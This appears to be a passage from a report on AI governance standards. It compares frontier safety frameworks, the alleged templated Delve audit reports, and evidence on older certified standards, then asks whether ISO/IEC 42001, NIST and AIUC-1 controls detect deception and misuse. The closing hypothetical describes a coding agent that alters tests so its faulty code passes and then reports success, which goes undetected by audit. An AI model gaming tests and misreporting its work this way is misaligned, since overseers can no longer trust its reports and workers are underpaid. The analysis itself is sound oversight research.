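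Security has a longer history than misuse prevention, and the best framework is much more precise about it. Amazon's framework scores 74% for security measures against theft and tampering, with nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. The highest score for safeguards against misuse is 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams had established practices to draw on, while people working on misuse did not. This fits the idea that professionals bring controls from earlier work, although the study didn't trace who wrote which passage.

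The scores measure what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than that. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed two frameworks as substantially implemented in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, partly on the basis of companies' own survey answers. It couldn't tell how far two others had been put into practice.

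Companies also get credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality. A company can score well for setting a capability threshold that is far too high to be useful, or for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. The researchers chose the criteria and their weights, drawing on a model of risk management that SaferAI's staff had helped develop. Different criteria would change the ranking. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI ranked Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

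SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, so readers can check them. It scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

### Why companies share headings more than commitments

Imitation could produce this pattern. A company that copies what is common will copy the outline, because every other framework has a similar one, but not a strong commitment that appears in a single framework, since few people notice it and nobody can yet tell whether it works. Copying the outline also requires little of the company and gives it much of the legitimacy that a framework brings.

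Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies had plenty of governance practices to copy. Yet the median company scores only 20% on governance, while a company that adopted its competitors' best commitments would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% for internal audit. So companies don't copy every familiar control available to them. In the analysis category, even the best commitments combined score only 39%, perhaps because good methods for measuring AI risk don't exist yet and there is little to copy.

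Cost is one reason a company might leave out a strong commitment, since an independent risk officer, for example, can delay a profitable release. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because some inexpensive commitments haven't spread either. A confidential reporting channel costs little compared with training a model, yet most companies score very low for letting staff report safety concerns anonymously and protecting them when they do. Anthropic and G42 each score 90%. Legal exposure may be another reason, since a precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one.

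Companies might also have good reasons not to copy a competitor. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores 90% for a commitment to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. That schedule may suit Naver but be far too slow for a developer that releases a new model every month. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. Cohere deliberately leaves out risks from autonomous AI, arguing that studies of their likelihood are still immature, though critics can dispute that judgment.

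One similarity hints at closer borrowing. Stelling and colleagues attribute the same list of criteria for deciding which risks to include to both OpenAI and Meta: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Two companies are unlikely to arrive at that combination independently. One may have taken it from the other, or both may have worked it out with others in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which they belong. Comparing dated drafts would help settle this.

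The present evidence suggests that the outline spread from METR and Anthropic to other developers. Governments then obtained promises from developers to follow it, and later made it a requirement. Copying explains the headings better than it explains the thresholds and commitments under them. The evidence doesn't show how much of the early spread came from imitation and how much from several companies recognizing the same danger.

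### Delve and the nearly identical audit reports

The evidence of reused text is much stronger in the case of Delve, a startup founded in 2023 that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents. In March 2026 an anonymous author who described working at a former Delve customer published a post accusing the company of faking compliance. The post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), analyzed hundreds of draft reports that had been accessible through a public spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive had told customers, in an email the post reproduces, that a document linking to draft audit reports had been public by mistake and that the accusations of fraudulent audits were false.

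DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files. One sentence about scanning devices for threats appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. The wording changed in batches. In early August 2025, for example, "The" appeared at the start of a sentence about organization charts, and later reports kept it. Independent authors are unlikely to make the same small edit at the same time, so the reports almost certainly came from a shared template.

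DeepDelver's more serious allegation is that the auditor's tests and results were the same in all 259 Type 2 reports in the files, each covering a period of months. Every report stated that the response to security incidents could not be tested "because there no security incidents reported," with the same word missing. They also all stated that no customer had left during the period and that no important staff roles had changed.

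Some companies will go three months without losing a customer, but if each of the 259 had even a 2% chance of losing one, the chance that none did would be about 0.5%, assuming the losses were independent. At 10% each, it would be less than one in a hundred billion. Another control required insurance against cyberattacks, but the result listed for it in every report was about whether an attack had occurred.

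The reports also weren't tailored to the companies they described. Customers supplied a short description, a network diagram, an organization chart and a signature, but most of the remaining text was the same across reports. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had filled in its part. The one report with a long, specific description of the company's security still had the standard tests and results, which didn't match that description.

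In a blog post on 20 March 2026, Delve called the accusations "misleading" and said they included inaccurate claims, as The American Bazaar reported. Delve's main argument, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, is that compliance platforms commonly offer a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so reports will overlap. Delve added that its templates were "starting points only" and that customers were responsible for reviewing and finalizing their own materials.

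This is a fair defense of a shared list of controls. Hundreds of small software companies use the same few cloud providers and need similar protections, and most would gain nothing from wording their own password rules. The defense is weaker for a shared description of the company's systems, which has to be true of each customer. It doesn't explain identical test results, because the accountant has to form an independent opinion from evidence about that company, and a conclusion written before anyone has described the company can't be based on such evidence.

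Copying a control is ordinary, and even careless copying is fraud only if someone knowingly presents false statements as true. DeepDelver alleges such deception, including ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and records of security training that employees hadn't done. If the allegations are true, this was a severe case of policy-practice decoupling, because the customers' reports described work that nobody did.

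The allegations remain unproven. DeepDelver is anonymous and had a grievance as a customer. Many of the files were also drafts, so an auditor could in principle have tested the controls later and found nothing to change. DeepDelver anticipated this defense and reported that the final versions matched the drafts apart from signatures and formatting. That makes the defense less plausible, but matching text still can't show what an auditor examined.

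DeepDelver's account of choosing Delve is one unhappy customer's story, but it shows how a company can imitate respected customers instead of checking what a supplier does. Delve's salespeople repeatedly named admired startups that used the product, and DeepDelver's company took this as a sign that Delve must be doing something right. The company had doubts about the process but went ahead. Afterwards, some large buyers accepted its report without reading it, while others asked for evidence that it couldn't provide, and it lost several deals.

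LiteLLM, a Delve customer that makes software for connecting applications to language models, also had a malware incident. The incident drew attention to its compliance documents, but it doesn't prove that they were false or that Delve caused the incident. Even if a SOC 2 report is honest, attackers can get in through a weakness that the tested controls don't cover, or after the period the report covers.

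One incident among hundreds of customers is also unsurprising. Suppose Delve had 300 customers and each had a 1% chance of a malware incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident would be about 95%, even if every audit had been excellent. If bad audits doubled the risk, the expected number of incidents would rise from three to six, and investigators couldn't tell from a single incident whether the audits were good or bad. To connect the incident with the audit, they would have to identify a control that should have stopped the malware, show that the report wrongly described the control as working, and show that a proper audit would have led LiteLLM to fix it.

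Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory around 3 April 2026 and asked its founders to leave the program, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), published by Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance services. By then Delve had also been accused of selling another startup's open-source software as its own. In a leaked message, Y Combinator described a breakdown of trust but made no finding about the audits. News coverage has not reported a confirmed penalty or ruling by a court, a regulator or the AICPA. The auditors' working papers would be the best evidence in any such case, because they should record who tested each control, when, and on what evidence.

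## Did earlier certified standards reduce the harms they were written for?

Delve is accused of supplying dishonest audit reports, but even an honest report's value depends on whether following the standard reduces harm. It is too early to tell whether the AI standards do. Standards for pollution, product quality and information security are decades old, and researchers have compared companies that adopted them with companies that didn't, or tested what remains unprotected when a company complies.

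### Why adopters and non-adopters are hard to compare

Companies usually choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that seek one may already have differed from the rest. This problem, called selection, can make a certificate look more or less effective than it is.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms. Half are careful, with a 5% chance of a data breach each year, and half are careless, with a 15% chance. The table shows the breach rates a researcher would find.

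| Who gets certified | What the certificate does | Breach rate, certified firms | Breach rate, other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of careful firms, 20% of careless ones | Nothing | 7% | 13% |
| 20% of careful firms, 80% of careless ones | Nothing | 13% | 7% |
| 20% of careful firms, 80% of careless ones | Prevents a third of breaches | 8.7% | 7% |

In the first row, a worthless certificate seems to cut breaches almost in half, and in the last row, a valuable one seems to increase them.

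Certification could attract either careful or careless firms. A careful firm already keeps most of the records an auditor wants, so getting certified takes little extra work. A careless firm may need the certificate more, because a customer or regulator has lost patience with it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats adverse selection, where careless firms are the ones that join, as one of the main challenges for voluntary programs. Another is moral hazard, where a firm does less once membership protects its reputation.

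Researchers can reduce the problem by matching each adopter with a similar company that didn't adopt, but they can match only on recorded traits. They can also follow the same company before and after it joins, but a company that joins after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway. Or they can model the decision to join and adjust for it, which requires assumptions that are hard to check. Assigning certification by lottery would be the surest method, but none of the studies below could do that.

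### A chemical industry code without outside checks

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a program with ten principles and six codes of practice, and made participation a condition of membership.

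The codes required certain activities but left the results to each company, much as a management-system standard does. One code required companies to keep reducing waste and releases but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Responsible Care was not a certified standard at the time, because it didn't require outside verification. Each company graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

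King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the program took effect. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

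Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, though companies with bad records may also have joined because they wanted help. After joining, members did not clean up faster than non-members, and they improved more slowly in the models that compared the two groups directly. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. It is safer to conclude that the program did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

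Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped indirectly by turning public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss that benefit.

Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Plants officially classified as the same type can make different products, and the models explained little of the variation in improvement. The study measured only toxic releases, while the codes also covered worker safety, transport and emergencies. Accidents like the one at Bhopal are too rare to compare in this way, so the program's effect on the harm that prompted it remains unknown.

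In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had since replaced the codes with a modernized management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. The industry thus answered the criticism about outside checks but did not dispute what had happened in the 1990s.

### Adding an outside auditor

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard published in 1996, also leaves the level of pollution to the company. But a company that wants a certificate has to let in an outside auditor every year. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

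Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American plants subject to air pollution law, 151 of which had the certificate by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant spent officially out of compliance. Because plants chose whether to join, they first modeled which ones did, using past violations, emissions, inspections, size and the surrounding neighborhood. They then estimated the effect of certification, adjusting for the factors that led plants to join.

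By one estimate, certification reduced the time plants spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 4 to 52 days. The effect was somewhat smaller among plants with perfect past records, which had less room to improve.

Most of this estimate comes from the adjustment. Without it, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a gap of only four days a year. The adjusted effect is larger because, under the model, the plants that joined would otherwise have done worse than average. Some evidence supports this. Plants that received more inspections were more likely to join, and plants with middling compliance records were more likely to join than those always or never in compliance. But the size of the estimated benefit depends on the model being right about how the plants would have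 done without the certificate.

Potoski and Prakash also acknowledge that the certified plants may have belonged to other voluntary programs that contributed to the improvement. And a plant can break the law by missing a report without polluting more. But their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006), reported that companies with ISO 14001 also polluted less on average, so the benefit probably went beyond paperwork.

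An average can hide large differences between certificate holders. Aravind and Christmann (2011) separated companies that had put real effort into ISO 14001 from those that had invested little in maintaining and updating their systems. According to a summary by Ferron Vilchez (2016), the second group's environmental performance did not differ significantly from that of companies without the standard. Both groups had the same certificate, so a customer couldn't have told them apart by asking for it.

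Research on decoupling often lacks this kind of evidence, which compares certificate holders by what they did. The comparison still has a selection problem, because companies that take a standard seriously may have better managers, who would have reduced pollution without it. Poor implementers may also have gained something, since the lack of a significant difference shows only that the study couldn't detect a gain.

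### A benefit to the company is not always a benefit to others

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, found some of the most favorable results for any ISO standard. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, were far less likely to go out of business afterwards than those that didn't.

To build the sample, Levine and Toffel used each company's recorded traits to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard in a given year, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt. This removes much of the difference that a simple comparison would pick up, but not differences that aren't recorded in any database, such as an owner's ambition or a large order that depended on getting certified.

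Companies that adopted the standard survived longer, but this fits two explanations. Better procedures may have improved their products, or customers may have preferred certified suppliers regardless of product quality. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that an organization can survive longer by adopting what others expect, so longer survival alone can't show that the standard improved the work.

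Injuries are a more informative measure, because a certificate alone doesn't prevent them. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not. The standard was written to make products and services consistent, so even a small improvement in worker safety would be a side benefit. The study didn't measure product defects, which a quality standard should reduce first.

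### Security technology and breaches in American hospitals

In information security, harm is also hard to measure because many breaches go unnoticed or unreported. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) used unusually broad data, following more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and identifying 938 breaches, mostly from a public database. Federal law requires hospitals to protect patient data but leaves them considerable choice of technology, so the study tests mandated security rather than a certificate.

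The researchers counted how many of ten security technologies, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners, each hospital used. Across all hospitals, those with more of them had more breaches, not fewer as the researchers had expected, and the gap tended to grow over time.

They then asked whether the technology worked better at hospitals that had built it into their daily routines ("substantive adopters") than at those that had it mainly for appearances ("symbolic adopters"). No database records which hospitals are which, so the researchers used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the nine years. In one group it rose steeply, and in the other it rose at first and then leveled off. The researchers checked which traits were associated with each group only after the model had sorted them.

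The group with the steep rise had more hospitals that were small, old, religious, for-profit, part of small chains, or slow to adopt new technology. The researchers labeled this group symbolic because theory had led them to expect symbolic adoption in such hospitals. They had also expected it in teaching hospitals, but most of these fell into the other group.

In the symbolic group, each additional security technology was associated with the odds of a breach growing about 6% faster each year. The substantive group showed no significant trend. Angst and colleagues conclude that symbolic adoption makes security spending less effective and that the benefits of substantive adoption take at least a year to appear. But even in the substantive group, hospitals with more technology did not have fewer breaches, and at best the group held steady while breaches in general were rising.

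The labels are the weakest part of the study. Nobody visited the hospitals to see how staff used the technology. The model formed the groups from the hospitals' breach records, so it isn't surprising that one group had a worse record. The traits give the labels some independent support, but a small for-profit hospital might have more breaches because it has fewer security staff, not because its security is for show.

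The count of 938 also needs care because it can include the same incident dozens of times. When a hospital chain suffered a breach, the researchers recorded one for every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most hospitals share patient records across their chain. This is defensible, but an earlier study that didn't count this way found 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, compared with 515 here.

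The model also implies that by 2013 the chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals had a recorded breach that year. If the model is right, the symbolic group included at most about one hospital in twenty, so a few unlucky chains could have strongly influenced the result.

The finding that more technology goes with more breaches doesn't mean that firewalls cause them. To check whether hospitals were just buying technology after a breach, the researchers compared technology in one year with breaches in another, and the results hardly changed. They suggest that well-publicized security may attract hackers. Hospitals with better monitoring may also discover more of their breaches, and those with more valuable data may buy more protection and face more attacks. A study of AI incidents would have similar problems, since a developer that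 looks hard for deception in its models will find more of it than one that doesn't.

### What perfect compliance leaves open

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined the standards themselves in *Compliance Cautions*, rather than comparing companies. They assumed that an organization followed a standard exactly and asked what could still go wrong. This avoids the selection problem, because it doesn't matter which organizations chose to comply.

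Researchers with security experience examined three American security standards, which cover federal tax records, payment cards and the electric grid. Between three and six of them read each standard line by line, recorded every problem they saw, and discarded those on which they couldn't all agree. This left 148 problems, ranging from low to extremely high risk. Some rules would expose data if an organization followed them. Others left out a necessary step, were too vague, or were impossible to enforce. For example, a rule might tell a company to remove a departing employee's access without giving a deadline, so a company that took a month would still comply.

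Four outside experts then reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, judged another 10 plausible elsewhere, and rejected 3. Two of the experts worked at New York City's cyber command, one had helped write the electric-grid standard, and one sat on the council that runs the payment-card standard. Their agreement is more convincing because people in these positions have little reason to exaggerate the faults of the standards they work with.

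The study doesn't show that three quarters of all 148 problems are real, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts more of the high-risk ones, and only one expert judged the problems in the card standard and another those in the grid standard. The researchers also didn't measure how many attacks the standards prevent, so a standard with fifty gaps may still be much better than none.

All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as checklists, although NIST has said that such programs are not meant to be used that way. If an auditor checks only the wording, a company has little reason to go beyond it. An outsider can find this form of means-ends decoupling by reading the rules. The card standard's owners made one change in response to the researchers' findings and were discussing others. The researchers also found that the standards had no clear process for reporting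 such flaws.

The electric-grid standard has been mandatory in the United States since 2008, and violations can bring heavy fines. Stevens and colleagues mention one energy company that had to pay $10 million. In *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who had written the standard, applied it or audited companies against it. The interviewees described unclear requirements, burdensome documentation, inconsistent judgments by auditors, and conflicts of interest. They also thought some requirements were out of date because updates depend on agreement within the industry.

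The same interviewees considered the standard important for security. Earlier evaluations reviewed in the study were also broadly favorable. They found that the standard had reduced many risks and given utilities a baseline of protection, although critics complained that some utilities treated it as a box-checking exercise. The interviews can't show how large the benefit is, because they were designed to find difficulties, the participants were volunteers, and the study has no data on attacks or outages. The study does show that a legally binding, regularly audited standard can still frustrate the people who use it, even though most of them would rather improve it than abolish it.

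### Inspectors who certified a faulty shop

A standard with good rules still depends on someone noticing when a company breaks them. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands require every business that handles card details to meet a common standard, PCI DSS. To keep its account with its bank, a business has to submit evidence of compliance. Small shops fill out a questionnaire about themselves and order a remote scan of their website every quarter. Usually, only businesses with more than a million card payments a year need an on-site audit.

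Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 known flaws they could switch on and off. A remote scanner could be expected to detect 29 of them, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could be certified. The researchers then bought scans from six services, priced from about $250 to $2,995 a year.

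All six services certified a version of the shop that still had major vulnerabilities. Some did so even after detecting a flaw that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database that anyone on the internet could reach. None of the officially approved services noticed that an attacker could type database commands into the shop's web forms, one of the best-known ways to break into a website. The paper reports in its detailed results that five of the six services broke the official scanning guidelines, but in its summary that none fully complied.

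This is strong evidence about the scans, because the researchers had planted the flaws and knew what each service should have found. But they tested only six services on one site, and they didn't examine on-site audits, which may be more thorough. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, two months before a breach that exposed 40 million payment cards, but one failure isn't enough to judge how well such audits usually work.

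The researchers next checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own scanner, designed to send as few requests as possible to avoid disrupting them. They found that 94% of the sites had at least one violation, and 86% had one serious enough that the site should not have passed. These figures measure how poorly businesses followed the rules, but not how many had card details stolen. They also don't show whether the sites would have been even less secure without the standard and the scans it asks for.

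Shops choose and pay the services that scan them, so a service that fails many shops may lose customers to a more lenient one. The study didn't test whether this explains the results. If it does, adding more scanning services would not help unless someone also checked their work, for example by having them scan test sites with known flaws.

### Conditions that went with real effects

No study has varied one feature of a standard at a time, so the best available evidence comes from comparing programs that differ in several ways. The table includes an American nuclear power program, which King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care, drawing on research by Joseph Rees.

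| Program | Who checked | What failure could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Expulsion, which never happened | Members cleaned up no faster than others |
| ISO 14001 at American plants | An outside auditor, every year | The certificate | About 25 fewer days a year in violation of air pollution law |
| Nuclear power program | An industry institute, backed by a government regulator | A shutdown order | Lower accident risk, according to Rees |
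| Payment cards, smaller shops | The shop itself and a scanning service it paid | The shop's account with its bank | Serious violations on 86% of the sites tested |
| Electric-grid security | Outside auditors | Large fines | Better basic protection, but no figures on attacks |

Independent inspection is the clearest difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001, since both asked for management activities and neither set a limit on pollution. In Potoski and Prakash's interviews, plant managers and regulators repeatedly said that the outside audit discouraged companies from neglecting the standard. But one study measured emissions and the other compliance with the law, in different years and industries, so the audit may not explain all of the difference in results. The card scans also show that outside inspection works only if the inspector is able to find the fault and willing to fail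 the customer.

Penalties seem to matter too. The nuclear industry's institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox infer that voluntary programs may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders," people who can find out how a company performs and have no stake in protecting it. But the nuclear industry had other advantages, since it had few companies and they hardly competed with one another, so none could gain much by cutting corners. King later listed similar conditions in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adding that successful programs have a forum where members can revise the rules.

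A threat of punishment has little effect if violations go undetected. The shops in the card study could have lost their bank accounts, but the scans seldom revealed the violations that should have led to a penalty. In the case of ISO 14001, government inspectors looked for violations independently of the certificate. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would have worked as well with weaker laws behind it, and their result is best understood as the effect of adding a certificate to existing public enforcement.

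Inspection and punishment are easier when outsiders can measure the results. Every large chemical plant had to publish its toxic releases, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could discover that the program wasn't working as promised. Emissions fell across the industry during the same years. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the main reasons were public pressure and more efficient production. The published figures may have helped create that pressure, but the study couldn't test this because it had no comparison group of plants that kept their releases secret.

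Reducing harm also depends on companies implementing the standard seriously. Aravind and Christmann's finding supports this, and the hospital study is consistent with it, though its groups are too uncertain to add much. Outsiders can encourage serious implementation but can't easily verify it from documents, since companies that put little effort into ISO 14001 had the same certificate as other certified companies.

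ISO/IEC 42001 resembles ISO 14001 on these points, and its auditors can impose no penalty stronger than withdrawing the certificate. Measured results and stronger penalties would have to come from elsewhere, such as a law with its own inspectors or a customer who tests the product before renewing the contract.

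## Do inherited controls reach deception and misuse of capabilities?

A pollution standard that sets no pollution limit still directs a company's attention to pollution. Whether an AI standard does the same for deception and capability misuse depends largely on what its controls cover. They can cover many other things, and a company can follow every control without examining either risk.

### The controls in ISO/IEC 42001

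Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups. India adopted the standard unchanged, and the full text is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The last column of the table below compares each group with common practice in information security.

| Group | Controls | What the company has to do | Inherited or new |
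|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy and review it | Inherited |
| Internal organization | 2 | Assign roles, give people a way to report concerns | Mostly inherited |
| Resources | 5 | List the data, tools, computers and people behind each system | Inherited, extended to data and models |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals, groups and society | New |
| Life cycle | 9 | Specify, test, deploy, monitor and log each system | Mixed |
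| Data | 5 | Control the quality, origin and preparation of data | Mostly new |
| Information for outsiders | 4 | Inform users, take reports of harm, plan for incidents | Mixed |
| Use | 3 | Set rules for responsible use and keep to the intended use | Mixed |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities, check suppliers | Inherited |

Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the company to document something, and none sets a result that a model has to achieve. The control on verification and validation comes closest to covering deception, but it lets the company choose its own tests and criteria. A supplier can satisfy it by testing only whether its hospital assistant calculates doses correctly. The supplier doesn't have to check whether the assistant claims to have read records it never opened.

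Beyond paperwork, the standard requires a company to monitor whether its controls are effective and to consider corrective action if they aren't achieving the intended results. According to a note to the definition of a control, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." But the company can judge effectiveness only against the risks it has listed, so this requirement doesn't cover unlisted risks either.

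Misuse gets more attention than deception. The impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse, and under the guidance in Annex B, companies should analyze how people could use a system to harm society. The examples include election interference and deepfakes, but not weapons. None of the 38 controls mentions deception, and neither do the seven headings for sources of risk in Annex C, as listed in the contents of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). The nearest headings are "Lack of transparency and explainability" and "Level of automation," and a company could reasonably put deception under either.

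One ordinary management control, which requires the company to have a process for reporting concerns, could help with deception indirectly. The guidance recommends anonymity, protection from reprisals and qualified staff with the power to investigate. An engineer who notices that an agent invents results could then report it. Few frontier safety frameworks commit to such a process as strongly.

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2024) matches each clause of ISO/IEC 42001 with controls from a security and privacy catalog, showing how much of the standard a security department would recognize. For example, it matches the clause on AI policy with a control on publishing security and data protection policies. One of the controls matched with the planning clauses is a regular risk assessment, which covers harm from unauthorized access, use, disclosure or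 modification. That doesn't cover an agent editing a file it has permission to edit. The catalog also has newer controls written for AI, including one on when to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Most of the matches are partial, so the mapping doesn't support the claim that ISO/IEC 42001 is just a renamed security standard.

### NIST's framework and its security controls

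The NIST AI Risk Management Framework groups its outcomes under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's context and risks, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the company does about the risks. NIST has published a crosswalk that lists these outcomes alongside the clauses of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

Some outcomes under Measure go further than the matching ISO controls. One is that the company demonstrates that a system is safe before deploying it and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Another is that it monitors how the system behaves in use. Both refer back to what the company identified under Map, so a company that never listed deception could report achieving both without having looked for deception.

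Two other outcomes partly make up for this. The company should regularly look for unanticipated risks and document any identified risk that it can't or won't measure. A software company that followed the second might have to write, "We do not check whether our agent's reports of its own work are true." Customers would find that useful to read, but without a certificate there is no auditor to insist that the company write it.

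NIST's generative AI profile comes closer to both risks. It has twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions, according to Dhiman. One area is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another is confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content. Tests for confabulation usually compare a model's answers with known facts. To find false reports by a model about its own work, testers also have to compare them with a record of what it did.

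NIST's SP 800-53 is a much older catalog of security and privacy controls for American federal systems. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed adapting it to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls selected and adjusted for a particular use. The five proposed overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. They aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so NIST deliberately drew nearly all of their content from information security. They should help protect against stolen model weights and leaked data, and they can limit what a deceptive agent can access.

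Such a control causes problems when a company assumes it covers more than it does. Open Security Architecture's *ISO 42001:2023 Control Mappings*, a community project, links vulnerability scanning to the ISO control on verification and validation. The link makes sense as a partial match, since a scan can find an outdated code library in an AI product, but scanning can't determine whether the product gives truthful answers. Dhiman warns that mappings between frameworks are often incomplete and sometimes misleading, and a company could easily take this one as permission to reuse its scan reports as validation records.

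### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that accountants now combine with SOC 2, has requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Its requirements on access, suppliers, logs and incident plans resemble those in security frameworks. The newer ones address harmful outputs, hallucinations and unsafe use of tools, and include tests by third parties. The society requirements cover misuse for cyberattacks and catastrophic harm.

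On paper, AIUC-1 covers misuse of capabilities, and its tests for hallucination could catch some deception. Its effect depends on who gets certified. A company that builds a customer service agent on another firm's model can filter dangerous requests to that agent, but it didn't train the model and can't see what the developer's other customers do with it. Someone who wants help with a pathogen would have little reason to use a certified customer service agent.

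### What the auditor would see

The table takes four problems and shows what a combination of these frameworks would produce for each.

| Problem | Relevant controls | Evidence an auditor would see | Would it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Access limits, encryption, alerts on large transfers | Access lists, alert records, proof that former staff lost access | Often, unless the thief used a valid account and copied slowly |
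| Leaked data | Access rules, data management, an incident plan | Permissions, logs of what the assistant retrieved, incident records | Often, if the logs record what each user was shown |
| Deception | Validation, monitoring, event logs | Test plans and results, a dashboard, logs | Only if someone compared the model's statements with what it had done |
| Capability misuse | Impact assessment, rules for use, filters, monitoring | A written assessment, terms of service, records of blocked requests | Seldom, because a successful request can look like ordinary use |

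Stolen weights and leaked data leave traces that security staff already know how to read, and a file that went to the wrong place is a problem whatever anyone intended. Misuse and deception usually leave records too, but those records don't look unusual. A biology student and a would-be poisoner may send a model the same question, and a model's false report that it finished a task looks like a true one.

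Kristin Butler, a deputy chief information security officer at a health company, similarly argues in *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room* that companies need to monitor how a model behaves as well as whether the system is available. Butler also complains that "human in the loop" has become "a design claim more than a control." This is one practitioner's opinion, but it comes from the profession that supplied most of the inherited controls.

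### A coding agent that altered its tests

A hypothetical company sells payroll software and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its coding agent makes 5,000 changes a year. In 60 of them, it can't get the code to work, so it alters the tests to accept the wrong answer and reports that all tests pass. One of those 60 changes makes the software underpay overtime.

The auditor begins with the risk assessment, which rates "agent writes incorrect code" as a medium risk and lists automated tests and human approval as the controls. The entry has an owner and a recent date. It is sound as a record, but it assumes that the tests stay the same while the agent works. The Statement of Applicability correctly lists the controls on validation, monitoring and logging as applicable.

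The auditor next looks at the validation record. Before the company adopted the agent, it tried it on 200 tasks and required it to pass the tests on at least 90% of them. The agent solved 164 and altered the tests on another 20, so the record shows 184 passes, or 92%. It had actually solved only 82% and should have failed. The auditor sees a criterion, a result above it and a manager's signature. Rerunning the original tests on the finished code would reveal the discrepancy, but the standard doesn't require the auditor to do so.

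The auditor samples 25 of the year's 5,000 changes. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 60 bad ones is about 26%. Even if it does, the auditor checks only whether a reviewer approved the change, and a reviewer did. That reviewer had read the agent's summary, which correctly said that all tests passed, but the tests had been altered.

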